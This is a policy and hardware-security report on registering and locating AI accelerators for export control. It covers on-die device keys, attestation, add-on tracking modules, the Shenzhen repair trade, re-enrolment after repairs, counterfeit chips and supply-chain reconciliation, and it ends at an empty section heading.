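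Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust built into the die itself. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022 so that companies could put the same block into their own chips. It derives its keys in DICE layers from a secret in the silicon. AMD makes the Instinct accelerators and Google makes the TPUs, so Caliptra could eventually give a registry one kind of on-die identity across several makers. It would also be easier to inspect than Nvidia's firmware, which is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together much of their account from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages.

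### The server's own identity

A server has a CPU, a motherboard and a small management processor that lets technicians control the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the makers of these parts provide their own proofs of authenticity. A CPU maker can prove that its silicon is genuine or restrict a CPU to one server manufacturer, and motherboard makers do something comparable for the management processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur argue that these methods let a buyer detect any meaningful change to the hardware during shipping. That holds for a forged or altered part that has to sign something. But checking each part separately shows only that each is genuine, not that they left the factory together, unless someone recorded the combination.

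Checking the CPU and the GPUs together is now fairly routine in confidential computing. In the Blackwell systems described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party verifies a signed statement from an Intel CPU together with the GPU's report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the certificates have been verified. Intel runs a service that verifies the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia, for up to eight GPUs per request. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia employees, proposes a common format for such combined results in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

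Nvidia's combined result is still a list of separate identities, with one overall verdict followed by separate claims for each device. If an owner replaced two of the eight GPUs with two other genuine ones, the next check would presumably still pass, with two new identifiers in the list. A registry would catch the swap by comparing the list with the one it recorded at installation, which takes little extra work because the checks already produce the data.

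To locate an accelerator, the landmark also has to time a reply signed with the accelerator's own key. If it timed a reply from the CPU and collected the GPU reports separately, it would locate only the CPU. The GPU reports could have come from another country over the internet, because the random number in a report proves that the report is recent but not that the GPU is nearby.

| Layer | What reading it proves | What it stays with | Substitution it permits |
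|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial or label | Somebody put this number here | The case, board or lid | A replica, or another part with a copied label |
| Number in board memory | Software reports that a board stores this number | The board | Another board with the same number, or a board without its accelerator |
| Security chip on the board | This security chip is present and powered | The security chip, and normally its board | A board without its accelerator, or the chip on another board |
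| Key in the accelerator's die | This die has just signed, with recognized firmware | The die, and in practice the package | A damaged accelerator that can still sign, or other hardware with an extracted key |
| CPU and motherboard identity | This CPU or motherboard is present | The server | A server with its accelerators removed or replaced |

### Why a separate key can stay behind

To hide a diverted accelerator from signed checks, a smuggler has to keep answering the checks at the declared site with the accelerator's identity after the hardware is gone, and keep the accelerator working abroad without that identity.

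A key in the die prevents identity transplant unless somebody extracts the key. A smuggler selling the chip in Shanghai has to ship the die, and the key goes with it, so a landmark in Malaysia gets a late reply or none.

A key stored in a separate part creates no such conflict. The board could stay in Malaysia with its security chip and continue signing while the package went to China and ran on another board. The scheme's cost would be that of removing the package without damaging it and finding a board that accepts it, which is work for the repair trade. As with a replica, anyone who tried to run a workload on the remaining board would expose it.

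Designers can make this harder in two ways. The security chip could be designed to sign only after exchanging signed messages with the accelerator's die, so a board left at the declared site without its package could not sign. The accelerator could also be designed to start only with its original security chip, so the smuggler would have to ship both. H100 GPUs don't seem to need the external chip to start. Gu and colleagues quote an Nvidia engineer who lists it in the start-up sequence as "if present".

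Both measures need a key, or something else that is hard to copy, in the accelerator's die. Otherwise the security chip can't distinguish the original accelerator from another of the same model. Once the die has its own key, the simplest course is to use that key directly for the location check. A separate security chip would be mainly useful for older accelerators whose dies have no key.

### One key for several dies

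So far this report has treated the die as the whole accelerator. That is nearly right for the H100, whose package contains one GPU die and several stacks of fast memory. Newer accelerators divide the work among several dies. Nvidia's main Blackwell data-center GPUs have two large compute dies in a package, and AMD's Instinct MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four others that handle memory and data traffic, plus eight memory stacks.

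The signature still identifies a single device. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* uses the same process and claims as for the H100, so a two-die GPU is apparently attested as one GPU with one unique identifier. The signature directly proves only that the key-holding part of the package works. The other dies and the memory accompany that part because the manufacturer sealed them all together.

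Suppose that a package has *N* equal compute dies and that one of them holds the key. If somebody could take the package apart, the share of its computing power that could leave while the key stayed and kept signing is at most

(N − 1) / N

If the identity key is in one of the compute dies, the share of computing power that could leave without it is zero for a package with one compute die, half for two, and seven eighths for eight. If the key is in a die that does no AI arithmetic, such as one that handles data traffic, all of the computing power could leave. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's own accounts differ on which of the H100's internal processors signs the report. This doesn't matter on the H100, because both candidates are on the same die, but it would matter in a package with several dies.

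For smugglers, moving a compute die into a new package is a theoretical option at best. Tiny, densely packed connections join the dies and memory stacks, and a compute die is worth little unless somebody can repackage it with working memory. The risk of destroying the silicon, which Gu and colleagues discuss, applies at least as much to removing a working die as to reading a key. For now, the dies stay together because the package is hard to take apart, and the signature does nothing more to bind them.

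A partly failed package is more realistic. If the key-holding die works and its neighbor doesn't, the unit might still authenticate as a genuine GPU of its model. How much can fail before signing fails too depends on the design. According to Gu and colleagues, an H100 copies part of its control firmware into the GPU's own memory at startup, so an H100 with no working memory might never respond. That is one reason to doubt that the signing part could run entirely alone. But the firmware needs only a small part of the 80 GB on the GPUs they tested, so most of the memory could be dead.

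A maker could extend the report to cover the whole package by giving each compute die and memory stack an identifier, which the key-holding die would read at start-up and include in what it signs. The report would then show whether any of these parts was missing or dead. This would take more work in the factory, and memory makers would have to cooperate, because Nvidia and AMD buy their memory stacks from other companies. An identifier would prove only that a part responded. To learn whether the part can still do its share of the work, the checker would have to give the accelerator a task.

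### Add-on modules

Some proposals add new security hardware to an accelerator because the existing chip lacks a feature or because regulators might not trust it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a secondary processor beside an existing AI chip could report the chip's location. They consider protection of the private key the main security issue. But even if the key is safe, the add-on has its own identity, so if somebody can separate it from the accelerator, it can keep answering from the declared site after the accelerator has been moved.

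As Scher and Thiergart outline it, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) is meant to solve this with an enclosure around the hardware that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A secure processor works alongside the AI chip and could, for example, save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

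The enclosure ties the secure processor's identity to the accelerator, so it has to surround both. If it protected only the secure processor, an owner could unplug the accelerator and leave the processor behind. The secure processor's other functions could also tie it to the accelerator. A secure processor that reads the accelerator's memory would detect the memory's removal, and an accelerator that can reach other chips only through the secure processor would be much less useful without it. Whether these functions would also expose a cheaper substitute of the same type depends on whether the secure processor checks the accelerator's own device key.

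With a retrofit, the identity is only as reliable as the installation. Someone has to verify that the accelerator going into the enclosure is the registered one and that it works, and, as with inspections, the owner shouldn't choose that person. The best evidence at installation is the accelerator's own signed report, so a retrofit works best on chips that already have a device key. Smugglers won't bring in accelerators they have already diverted, and if a registry lists those accelerators, their absence gives the regulator a lead.

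An enclosure that destroys an expensive accelerator when it detects tampering must also avoid false alarms and give technicians an authorized way to open it for repairs. O'Gara and colleagues treat robust tamper protection as an open research problem for all such mechanisms, particularly if the attacker may be a state. This protection is central to FlexHEG but is also its least proven part.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and puts the new hardware inside the accelerator's package. The design, from Texas A&M University, adds a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and an interlock, which is a circuit that can stop the accelerator from computing. Each approved site gets a private 5G cell, which a licensed carrier runs so that the owner doesn't control it. At random times, a remote verifier sends a challenge through the cell, and the package returns a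 sealed reply that identifies the package and the cell it is using. If the reply is valid and arrives in time, the verifier sends back a signed "lease", and the interlock allows computing only while the lease lasts.

The radio is inside the package because, Rajaraman and colleagues argue, an owner could lengthen the link between the radio and the key if they were in different places. The deadline for replies would then have to allow for the extra delay, which would give an attacker room to hide a fiber relay. The same problem applies to every add-on. In the paper's simulations, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the deadline was 2.60 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 260 km, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed over 300 km or more. That is precise enough to tell Seoul from Qingdao. With an ordinary 5G configuration, it rejected every relayed reply only when the relay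 was at least 2,000 km long.

The lease also makes a smuggled accelerator useless in Shanghai, even if the declared site has a perfect decoy, because the chip stops computing without regular leases. But a strict interlock can hurt honest owners. The earlier design that Rajaraman and colleagues adapted permanently erases a key after a failed check. When they applied this rule to their simulated replies, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, because the deadline rejects about one in a thousand honest replies. With leases, no honest chip lost more than one round.

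The evidence for 5G CATS covers only timing. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated one device on an otherwise empty cell and assumed that the package resists tampering. They haven't built the hardware, so they haven't tested how firmly the interlock controls the GPU or how hard it would be to bypass. The radio and the GPU would presumably be separate dies, so the key and the computing power would again be in different pieces of silicon, held together by the package. The link would be stronger if the GPU's own device key also had to sign the reply, because neither die could then produce a valid reply alone.

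The two designs would also reach the market at different speeds. 5G CATS could cover only future accelerators because it needs a new package, and Transformer reports the view that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. It also needs private 5G cells at every approved site. FlexHEG could in principle cover existing accelerators, but its enclosure has to hold together parts that the manufacturer did not seal in one package.

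## What happens to identity when a die or board is moved or repaired?

Shops in China already repair Nvidia hardware that the US bars Nvidia from selling there, and other workshops move GPUs from gaming cards to new circuit boards by the thousand. Whether a registry would show these repairs and transfers depends on whether the identity is stored on the board or in the die.

### The repair trade in Shenzhen

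BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, describes two firms in Shenzhen that mostly fix H100s. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and tests its repairs in a room with space for 256 servers. The other switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and can handle up to 200 a month. The two firms say around a dozen companies offer such repairs.

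The work includes repairing fans, testing software, and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory. The larger firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and the smaller one charges about a tenth of the GPU's original price. Chinese law allows this trade. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, and its spokesperson called using them without approved support a "nonstarter", which seems inconsistent with the demand that the shops report.

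These repair prices give a rough idea of the cost of getting around an identity that stays with the board. The servers in the Georgia case cost about $227,000 each, or around $28,000 per accelerator if each held eight. If moving a package to another board costs about as much as a repair, it would add 5–10% to the smuggler's cost per accelerator. The figure could be higher because the smuggler would also need a board that accepts the package.

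### Gaming GPUs on new boards

The trade in rebuilt gaming cards shows more directly that dies move between boards. In October 2023, the US added Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, to its China export ban. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators* reported soon afterwards that companies were removing the GPU and memory from these cards and putting them on custom boards for servers. One factory manager told the Financial Times that he oversaw the dismantling of more than 4,000 cards in one December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*.

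A kit with a replacement board and cooler for the RTX 4090 costs only about $142, according to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB*, and the finished card has 48 GB of memory instead of 24. One such card sells for $3,400, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400*. Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* describes a prototype of the newer RTX 5090 with four times its normal memory. Workshops now rebuild RTX 5090s on industrial lines and run each one for 24 hours before sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China*.

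Nobody has published a total for rebuilt cards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* cites another Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies bought more than a million such GPUs in one year. Many of them probably stayed on their original boards.

Adding memory is easier on gaming cards than on data-center accelerators because a gaming card's memory chips sit on the board beside the GPU. An H100's memory is inside the package, so it moves with the package. The rebuilt cards show that the skill, machines and supply of boards exist for gaming GPUs, but not that anyone has moved H100 packages in quantity. They also aren't evidence of anyone doing this to fool a tracking scheme, since no such scheme exists yet.

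### What a registry would show

A registry that identifies each accelerator by its board, through a serial number or security chip, would record the same repair differently from one that identifies it by the device key in the die.

| Event | Board-level identity | Die-level identity |
|---|---|---|
| A shop fixes a fan or a small part on the board | No change | No change |
| A shop moves a working package to a new board | The old identity disappears and another takes its place | No change |
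| A shop puts a new package on the old board | No change, although the accelerator is a different one | The old key disappears and a new one takes its place |
| The maker replaces the whole accelerator | A new identity | A new identity |
| A smuggler keeps the board and ships the package to China | No change, if the board can still answer | A late reply or none |

A board-level registry raises an alarm when an honest owner moves a working package off a broken board, but misses a package that is removed from its board and sent to China. Rebuilding a gaming card also leaves behind the original board, with its genuine label and stored serial number but no GPU. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Modded RTX 4090 With 48 GB VRAM Finally Gets Tested Out* links to a report of a buyer who removed the GPU and memory from an RTX 4090 and returned the card to the seller, much as an owner might show an inspector a decoy.

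A die-level registry gets both cases right, but it would give the same answer for a 24 GB card and its 48 GB rebuild, because Nvidia's signed reports don't list memory size. Changed firmware would show up in a report, though, and at least one technician loaded modified firmware onto a rebuilt 4090, according to the Tom's Hardware article on the $142 kit.

### How often honest owners swap accelerators

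The replacement rate of 0.45% a year, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 895 days of operation for its 448 A100s and 146 days for its 608 H100s. Staff replaced four A100s that wouldn't start and two H100s with memory faults that the chips' own repair functions couldn't fix. Six replacements in 11.7 million GPU-hours, or about 1,340 GPU-years, is a rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, a registry of 100,000 similar accelerators would record about 450 legitimate replacements annually.

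The yearly rate is uncertain because it is based on only six replacements. The 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.97%, or 160 to 970 replacements a year among 100,000 accelerators. The H100 rate alone is 0.82%, but it is based on two events. Delta's accelerators were also used less heavily than an AI company's would be, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The count also excludes the testing period before regular operation, when staff replaced some hardware and A100 errors were about ten times as frequent. A new data center would go through that period just as its chips were entering the registry.

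Figures from larger fleets are higher but measure something else. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), a conference talk by two Nvidia engineers, uses an illustrative failure rate of 0.01%, or about one failure a day among 10,000 GPUs. Taken as a daily rate, that is 3.7% a year. Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about 6% a year if each had led to a replacement. Many presumably didn't, because restarting a GPU often clears the fault. The highest estimate comes from industry sources, who told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and that some in China have run around the clock for years.

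| What the figure counts | Yearly rate | Events a year among 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements of Delta's A100s | 0.36% | 360 |
| Replacements of Delta's H100s | 0.82% | 820 |
| Replacements at Delta, both models | 0.45% | 450 |
| Failures of any kind, in the Nvidia engineers' illustration | 3.7% | 3,700 |
| GPU faults that interrupted Meta's training | 6% | 6,100 |
| Repairs of any kind, on the Chinese sources' account | 20–50% | 20,000–50,000 |

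The Shenzhen shops' repair capacity is another reason to doubt that Delta's 0.45% annual rate holds everywhere. At full capacity, the two shops could repair 8,400 AI chips a year. If China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the median estimate, and they fail at Delta's rate, the dozen or so repair firms would together see only about 3,000 failures a year. The shops may not run at full capacity, their figures may be advertising, and China also has legally bought accelerators. But the most likely explanation for the gap is that heavily used chips need repair more often than Delta's chips needed replacing.

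For a registry, the important number is how often identities change. Replacing a fan changes neither kind of identity, so most of the repairs in the last row would never appear in the registry. Temporary failures can still make an accelerator miss a ping. Cui and colleagues recorded more than 16,000 serious errors at Delta, which left its servers unavailable 0.6–0.7% of the time. At that rate, 600 to 700 of 100,000 accelerators would fail to answer a ping at any given moment, although nobody had moved them. Two of the recoveries the study describes took 19 and 23 hours, so a regulator should repeat a failed ping over several days before treating it as a lead.

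### Tighter binding means more false alarms

Changes multiply if the identity covers more hardware. Let *r* be the yearly chance that an owner replaces one accelerator, and let *k* be the number of accelerators that share a combined identity. The chance that the combined identity changes within a year is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r at 0.45%, P is 3.5% for an eight-accelerator server and 28% for a 72-accelerator rack. If everything in a changed rack must be registered again, a registry of 100,000 accelerators in such racks would have to re-register about 27,700 of them every year because of about 450 failures. With r at 6%, nearly every rack would change each year. These figures exclude CPUs, network cards and power supplies, which also fail.

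A registry can avoid most of this by keeping each accelerator's identity separate and recording its neighbors as a list. When one entry changes, the other 71 stay valid. A key that depends on both the die and the board creates a similar problem, because the regulator has to check every legitimate board replacement.

### Re-enrolment after a repair

Enrolment is the step that puts an accelerator's identity into the registry, along with its owner and site. Re-enrolment repeats the step after a repair or replacement. No accelerator registry has published rules for this, but any workable version would need roughly these steps:

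1. The owner reports the failure and names the identity that is going out of service.
2. The replacement signs a fresh challenge with its own device key, and the registry operator checks that the maker made it and that no other site has it registered.
3. Someone confirms what happened to the old accelerator.
4. The operator closes the old entry, opens the new one and links the two.
5. From then on, any answer from the old identity triggers an investigation.

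If an accelerator's key depends on the board as well as the die, a repair can change the key. The maker can then certify the new key only if the die also has a permanent identity of its own, such as the H100's fused key.

Re-enrolment is dangerous because it gives an owner an official way to account for a missing identity. A smuggler can report a working accelerator as dead and send it to China, and it will no longer be required to respond to the registry. If the maker also sends him a free replacement, he has gained an accelerator. This requires no soldering or fake hardware. He can also misuse the certification step by presenting a different die on the old board as the repaired original, which would give an identity transplant an official record.

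Regulators can limit false failure reports by counting the replacements each owner reports. At Delta's rate of four or five replacements a year per 1,000 accelerators, an owner with 1,000 accelerators would need ten or more replacements in fewer than one year in fifty. An owner who wants to stay under ten can therefore report only about five working accelerators as dead each year. A hundred such owners would divert about 500 accelerators a year, far fewer than the 169,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gives as its median estimate of smuggling in 2024.

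That limit depends on knowing the true failure rate. If regulators believed that 6% a year was normal, an owner whose accelerators failed at 0.45% could hide more than 50 diverted units per 1,000. Regulators would need failure rates for each model, by age and how hard owners run the chips, and the makers are best placed to supply them.

### Returned parts and signed repair records

The most direct control is to make the owner hand over the failed accelerator. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under warranty, which normally lasts three years, so newer chips already have an exchange process. A registry could mark a dead accelerator as retired only after the maker has received it. If the maker ships the replacement first, the owner will temporarily hold both identities, and the registry should keep the old one open until the maker receives the failed part.

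After the warranty ends, the owner has less reason to return failed parts. H100s sold in 2023 are reaching that point in 2026. A refundable deposit on replacements, or a rule that an unreturned accelerator counts as missing, could preserve the incentive. Neither helps with an accelerator destroyed in a fire or scrapped by an independent shop, so the registry would need a category for parts whose fate can't be proven. An owner with many such parts would be a natural target for inspection.

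A part returned as broken needs the same laboratory check as one recalled in a random return request, because a smuggler could buy a broken A100 cheaply and return it in place of a working one. For random returns, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners ship the chips within 24–48 hours to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would be trained to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. That training wouldn't be enough to identify an accelerator too broken to sign a challenge, as Delta's four dead A100s presumably were.

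A signed repair record would narrow the opening further. The repairer, with a key that the maker or regulator has certified, signs a statement that gives the old identity, the new identity, the board, the date and the fault. If a repairer signs false records, the regulator knows whose they are. The records also allow an accounting check across separate companies:

replacements in the registry = spare accelerators the maker shipped = failed accelerators the maker received

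An owner who reports false failures will violate the second equality, and one who installs gray-market accelerators will violate the first. Spares complicate the count because honest owners may hold many accelerators that are not in use. Cui and colleagues project that a large system needs about 5% extra capacity to keep jobs running 99.9% of the time. The registry should enroll spares on delivery. If it enrolled them only on installation, an owner could divert a spare before the registry had any record of it.

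These controls depend on the repairer's honesty. A dishonest repairer could sign for a failure that never happened, much as the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case allegedly helped with an audit. Requiring failed parts to be returned is a better safeguard than a signature, because an accomplice would also have to produce a dead accelerator.

### Parts pairing in phones

Phone makers have already tried tight binding on a large scale through parts pairing. The maker registers components such as the screen or fingerprint sensor to one phone, and a replacement works fully only if the maker's software accepts it.

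Pairing can stop real attacks, but it can also disable devices after ordinary repairs. In early 2016, iPhones that had gone through independent repairs stopped working after a software update and displayed "Error 53". Apple explained that the phone was checking whether the fingerprint sensor in the home button matched the chip that guards the phone's secrets, since an attacker could have used a malicious sensor to get into the phone. But the check couldn't distinguish a malicious sensor from one fitted in an ordinary repair, and it disabled the whole phone. Apple soon released a fix that restored the phones but left the fingerprint reader switched off. In 2018 an Australian court fined Apple A$9 million for misleading customers about their rights to a remedy.

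A later case resembles identity transplant more closely. After the iPhone 13 came out in 2021, independent repairers found that a new screen disabled Face ID, the phone's face recognition. They could keep it working by moving a small chip that carried the screen's identity from the old screen to the new one, so ordinary repair shops learned to do transplants for legitimate repairs. Apple then changed the software so that a new screen no longer disabled Face ID. An accelerator whose identity sits in a separate security chip would create the same demand for transplants, and smugglers would then have trained technicians to recruit.

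Lawmakers responded by restricting how makers use pairing. For devices first sold from 2025, Oregon's 2024 law bars makers from using it to block a working replacement part, reduce a device's performance or show misleading warnings about the part. Colorado passed similar rules, which took effect in 2026. The European Union's right-to-repair directive, which applied from July 2026, prohibits hardware and software techniques that impede repair unless the maker has a legitimate and objective reason. Oregon's law covers consumer electronics, and the directive's product list includes servers but gives repair rights to consumers, not cloud companies. Neither would directly stop a regulator from requiring pairing in data-center accelerators, but a maker could use such a requirement to shut out independent repairers, which these laws try to prevent.

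The laws mostly target pairing that disables or degrades a device. A registry only needs the identity to change visibly when someone changes the hardware. An accelerator on a new board could keep working while its next signed report showed the new combination, and the owner could then have a set time to produce a repair record. This would take an honest owner some time in paperwork but no computing time. A smuggler's accelerators would also keep working, so this design helps regulators find diverted accelerators but doesn't make them less useful.

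Apple has moved to make re-enrolment easier. In 2024 it announced that used genuine parts would work in newer iPhones after calibration on the phone, and that it would extend its theft lock to parts, so that a phone could detect a component taken from a locked one. A registry could use a similar check on where a part came from. Before accepting a used accelerator as a replacement, it would check whether the accelerator's identity is retired, missing or still expected to respond from somewhere else.

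The phone model fails for chip tracking because it relies on the owner to approve repairs. Apple can let a phone's owner authorise a repair because the owner wants the lock to stop thieves, but a chip's owner may be the smuggler.

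## How do counterfeit and relabeled accelerators get into a registry?

Location checks and repair records are compared with an accelerator's registry entry, so they depend on that entry being correct. Before the first check, a dishonest buyer can register an old gaming chip as an H100, or keep an H100 out of the registry by calling it a generic computer part.

### Seven classes of counterfeit

The usual classification of fake chips comes from *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014), a survey of counterfeits and how to detect them. The right-hand column below applies its seven classes to tracked accelerators.

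| Class | What the seller does | Use for hiding diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Sells a used part as new | Brings an old identity back into circulation |
| Remarked | Changes the markings so that a part passes for another | Disguises a controlled chip, or gives its name to a cheap one |
| Overproduced | Makes more parts than the designer ordered | Supplies working chips that no sales record lists |
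| Out-of-specification | Sells parts that failed the maker's tests | Supplies cheap stand-ins, some of which may still sign |
| Cloned | Copies the design | Very little |
| Tampered | Alters the die, package or firmware | Could weaken the checks a chip runs on itself |
| Falsely documented | Forges certificates or revision records | Supports a false entry |

Recycled and remarked parts account for more than 80% of counterfeit incidents, according to Guin and colleagues, and the industry's test standards mainly address those two types. But these incidents involve sellers who want a better price for a cheap part, whereas a smuggler wants an expensive part to disappear from the record. False documents are at least as useful for that as counterfeit parts.

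Cloning is the least important route into a registry. Copying an H100 would take a factory about as advanced as the one that makes it, and the copy still wouldn't have a device key certified by Nvidia. *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2021), a set of University of Florida slides, says anyone from a small firm to a large corporation can clone chips, but that can only apply to simpler ones. The slides also trace overproduced and out-of-specification parts to untrusted foundries and assembly plants. Few companies can make or package advanced accelerators, so regulators could audit those companies closely.

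Some sellers already pass off used GPUs as new. Police in Binzhou, China, arrested 22 people over a scheme to clean, repackage and sell graphics cards from cryptocurrency mines, according to PC Gamer's *Million dollar GPU counterfeiting ring busted by Chinese police*. The police valued the cards at over $2 million. A recycled accelerator would cause trouble in a registry because it might still be registered to its previous owner.

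### Fake models in firmware and silicon

A graphics card reports its model from firmware stored on the board, and sellers have rewritten that firmware to name a better card. gHacks' *Latest GPU-Z detects some fake NVIDIA cards* gives the example of a GeForce GTS 450 that appears as a GTX 1060, a card nearly six years newer. In 2018 TechPowerUp added a check for such cards to its diagnostic program, GPU-Z. The program's change log lists 14 older Nvidia chips that it can recognize under a newer name.

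GPU-Z puts the word "FAKE" in front of the model name when it detects a fake Nvidia card. It could catch a supposed RTX 2060 that contains a much older chip, according to PC Gamer's *GPU-Z will now tell you if the Nvidia graphics card you bought*, but only once the buyer has the card. TechPowerUp said in Tom's Hardware's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards* that most of these cards sell in China, although some reach Western buyers through eBay. This kind of relabeling should be much harder on an H100, because it accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

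More recent fakes contain the wrong chip. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* describes a customer who paid about $1,394 per card. Three of the four cards contained older RTX 30-series chips with altered engravings, and none of the three worked. The technician recognized the older chips partly by a QR code that sits in a slightly different place on their package.

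In 2026 the American shop Northwest Repair received a fake RTX 4090. Someone had ground the markings off its GPU and memory chips and engraved new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake*. The work left an odd-looking solder pad and faint streaks on the board, but the repairer needed a microscope to see that the chips had been shaved. He thought only a factory could have done it, though that may overstate the difficulty, because the card was dead and it's much easier to solder on a chip that never has to run. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* reports that the board came from a real RTX 4090, so a registry of boards would have accepted the card as genuine.

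Working but weaker chips are harder to detect, because exposing them requires a test of computing power. The same is true of false GPU listings on computing marketplaces, where the renter never sees the card.

There is much less public evidence for data-center accelerators. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer of second-hand H100 plug-in cards asks why they report the model number of the H100 made for eight-GPU boards. The cards also had unexpected warranty stickers. The reply doesn't establish whether they were counterfeit or refurbished. According to the reply, attestation would succeed even if someone had moved a chip from one product to the other, so a registry can't rely on attestation alone to decide which product an entry describes.

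### Three kinds of wrong entry

A phantom entry has no real device behind it. It can come from a typing mistake, an invented serial number or a dead card registered under a false identity. A buyer who receives 1,000 accelerators could send 400 to China and enter 400 invented serial numbers in their place, so his total still matches the invoice. A regulator can catch this by checking the maker's list, which won't contain the invented numbers. If the buyer enters the diverted chips' real numbers instead, the list won't help, and the regulator has to check for signed replies from the chips.

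A controlled chip can also enter the records as an uncontrolled one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a complaint against Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Straw buyers allegedly obtained Nvidia GPUs by claiming they were for customers in the US or in countries that need no license. Workers in several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a fake company, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Another defendant, Yuan, allegedly helped organize sham inspections, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

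A registry that relied on export filings would have no record of these GPUs, and nothing would appear to be missing. The gap would be visible only if the registry also covered domestic sales, because the maker's records would then include GPUs that an American customer bought but nobody registered. A customs officer who opened a box could also catch the relabeling, since the chips themselves are unchanged.

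The third error is two devices with one identity. This can happen when someone copies a label or, with more effort, a key. Maarten Bron of the testing company Keysight warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that someone who extracted the identifiers from a decommissioned chip could in theory make another CPU or GPU pass for it. Honest owners can cause the same error by selling an accelerator and forgetting to close their entry.

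A registry can reject an identification number that is already registered. It could also detect a copied key if replies came from two distant places, but a smuggler would keep the diverted copy offline. The duplicate would then be discovered only by accident, for example through a repair or a leaked document.

### A worked reconciliation

Each company in the supply chain keeps its own count, and these counts should agree. If a package contains *N* compute dies, then

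good dies from the foundry = N × finished packages + dies rejected in packaging + dies in stock

finished packages = packages sold + packages in stock

packages sold = registry entries + packages in transit + packages in resellers' stock

Suppose a chip maker sells two products. Model A needs an export license and has two dies per package. Model B is weaker and needs no license. The foundry delivers 20,800 good dies for model A. The packaging plant returns 10,000 finished packages and 700 rejected dies, and has no dies left in stock. The maker sells 9,800 units of model A, keeps 200, and sells 5,000 units of model B. Assume every unit sold has had time to reach its buyer. Buyers register 9,700 units as model A and 5,100 as model B.

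| Records compared | Expected | Found | What the gap points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A dies delivered, against dies packaged or rejected | 20,800 | 20,700 | 100 dies missing, enough for 50 accelerators |
| Model A packages finished, against sold or in stock | 10,000 | 10,000 | No gap |
| Model A sold, against model A entries | 9,800 | 9,700 | 100 controlled units entered as something else, or never entered |
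| Model B sold, against model B entries | 5,000 | 5,100 | Probably the same 100 units, entered as the weaker model |
| Model A entries, against those with a number the maker issued | 9,700 | 9,640 | 60 phantom entries |
| Those entries, against the different numbers among them | 9,640 | 9,600 | 40 entries that repeat another unit's identity |
| Those numbers, against signed replies | 9,600 | 9,200 | 400 units that are broken, switched off or gone |

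None of this shows in the totals, because the maker sold 14,800 accelerators and the buyers entered 14,800. Counting each model separately reveals the 100 misdescribed units, but finding the phantoms and duplicates requires comparing the identity numbers one by one. In all, 200 model A identities are missing from the model A entries: 100 misdescribed, 60 replaced by phantoms and 40 by duplicates. The maker can identify each of the 200 and its first buyer.

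The 100 missing dies have not caused a registry error yet. They may be rejects that nobody counted, or somebody may have taken them to build accelerators outside the maker's books. If an owner registered one of those accelerators, the entry would look like a phantom until an inspector found a working device, because the maker never issued the device's number.

Some gaps will be innocent. One wrong digit in a serial number produces both a phantom and a missing identity, just as a deliberate swap does. The regulator can ask the owner to have the accelerator sign a challenge, which would show its true identity. Of the 400 units that don't reply, around 60 would be out of service at any moment if they were unavailable as often as the servers at the Delta supercomputer, which leaves 340 to explain.

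Everyone also has to count in the same unit. If a distributor counts boards with eight accelerators each and a data center counts single accelerators, the deployment count will be eight times the sales count even though nothing is wrong.

### Records from the buyer and from the maker

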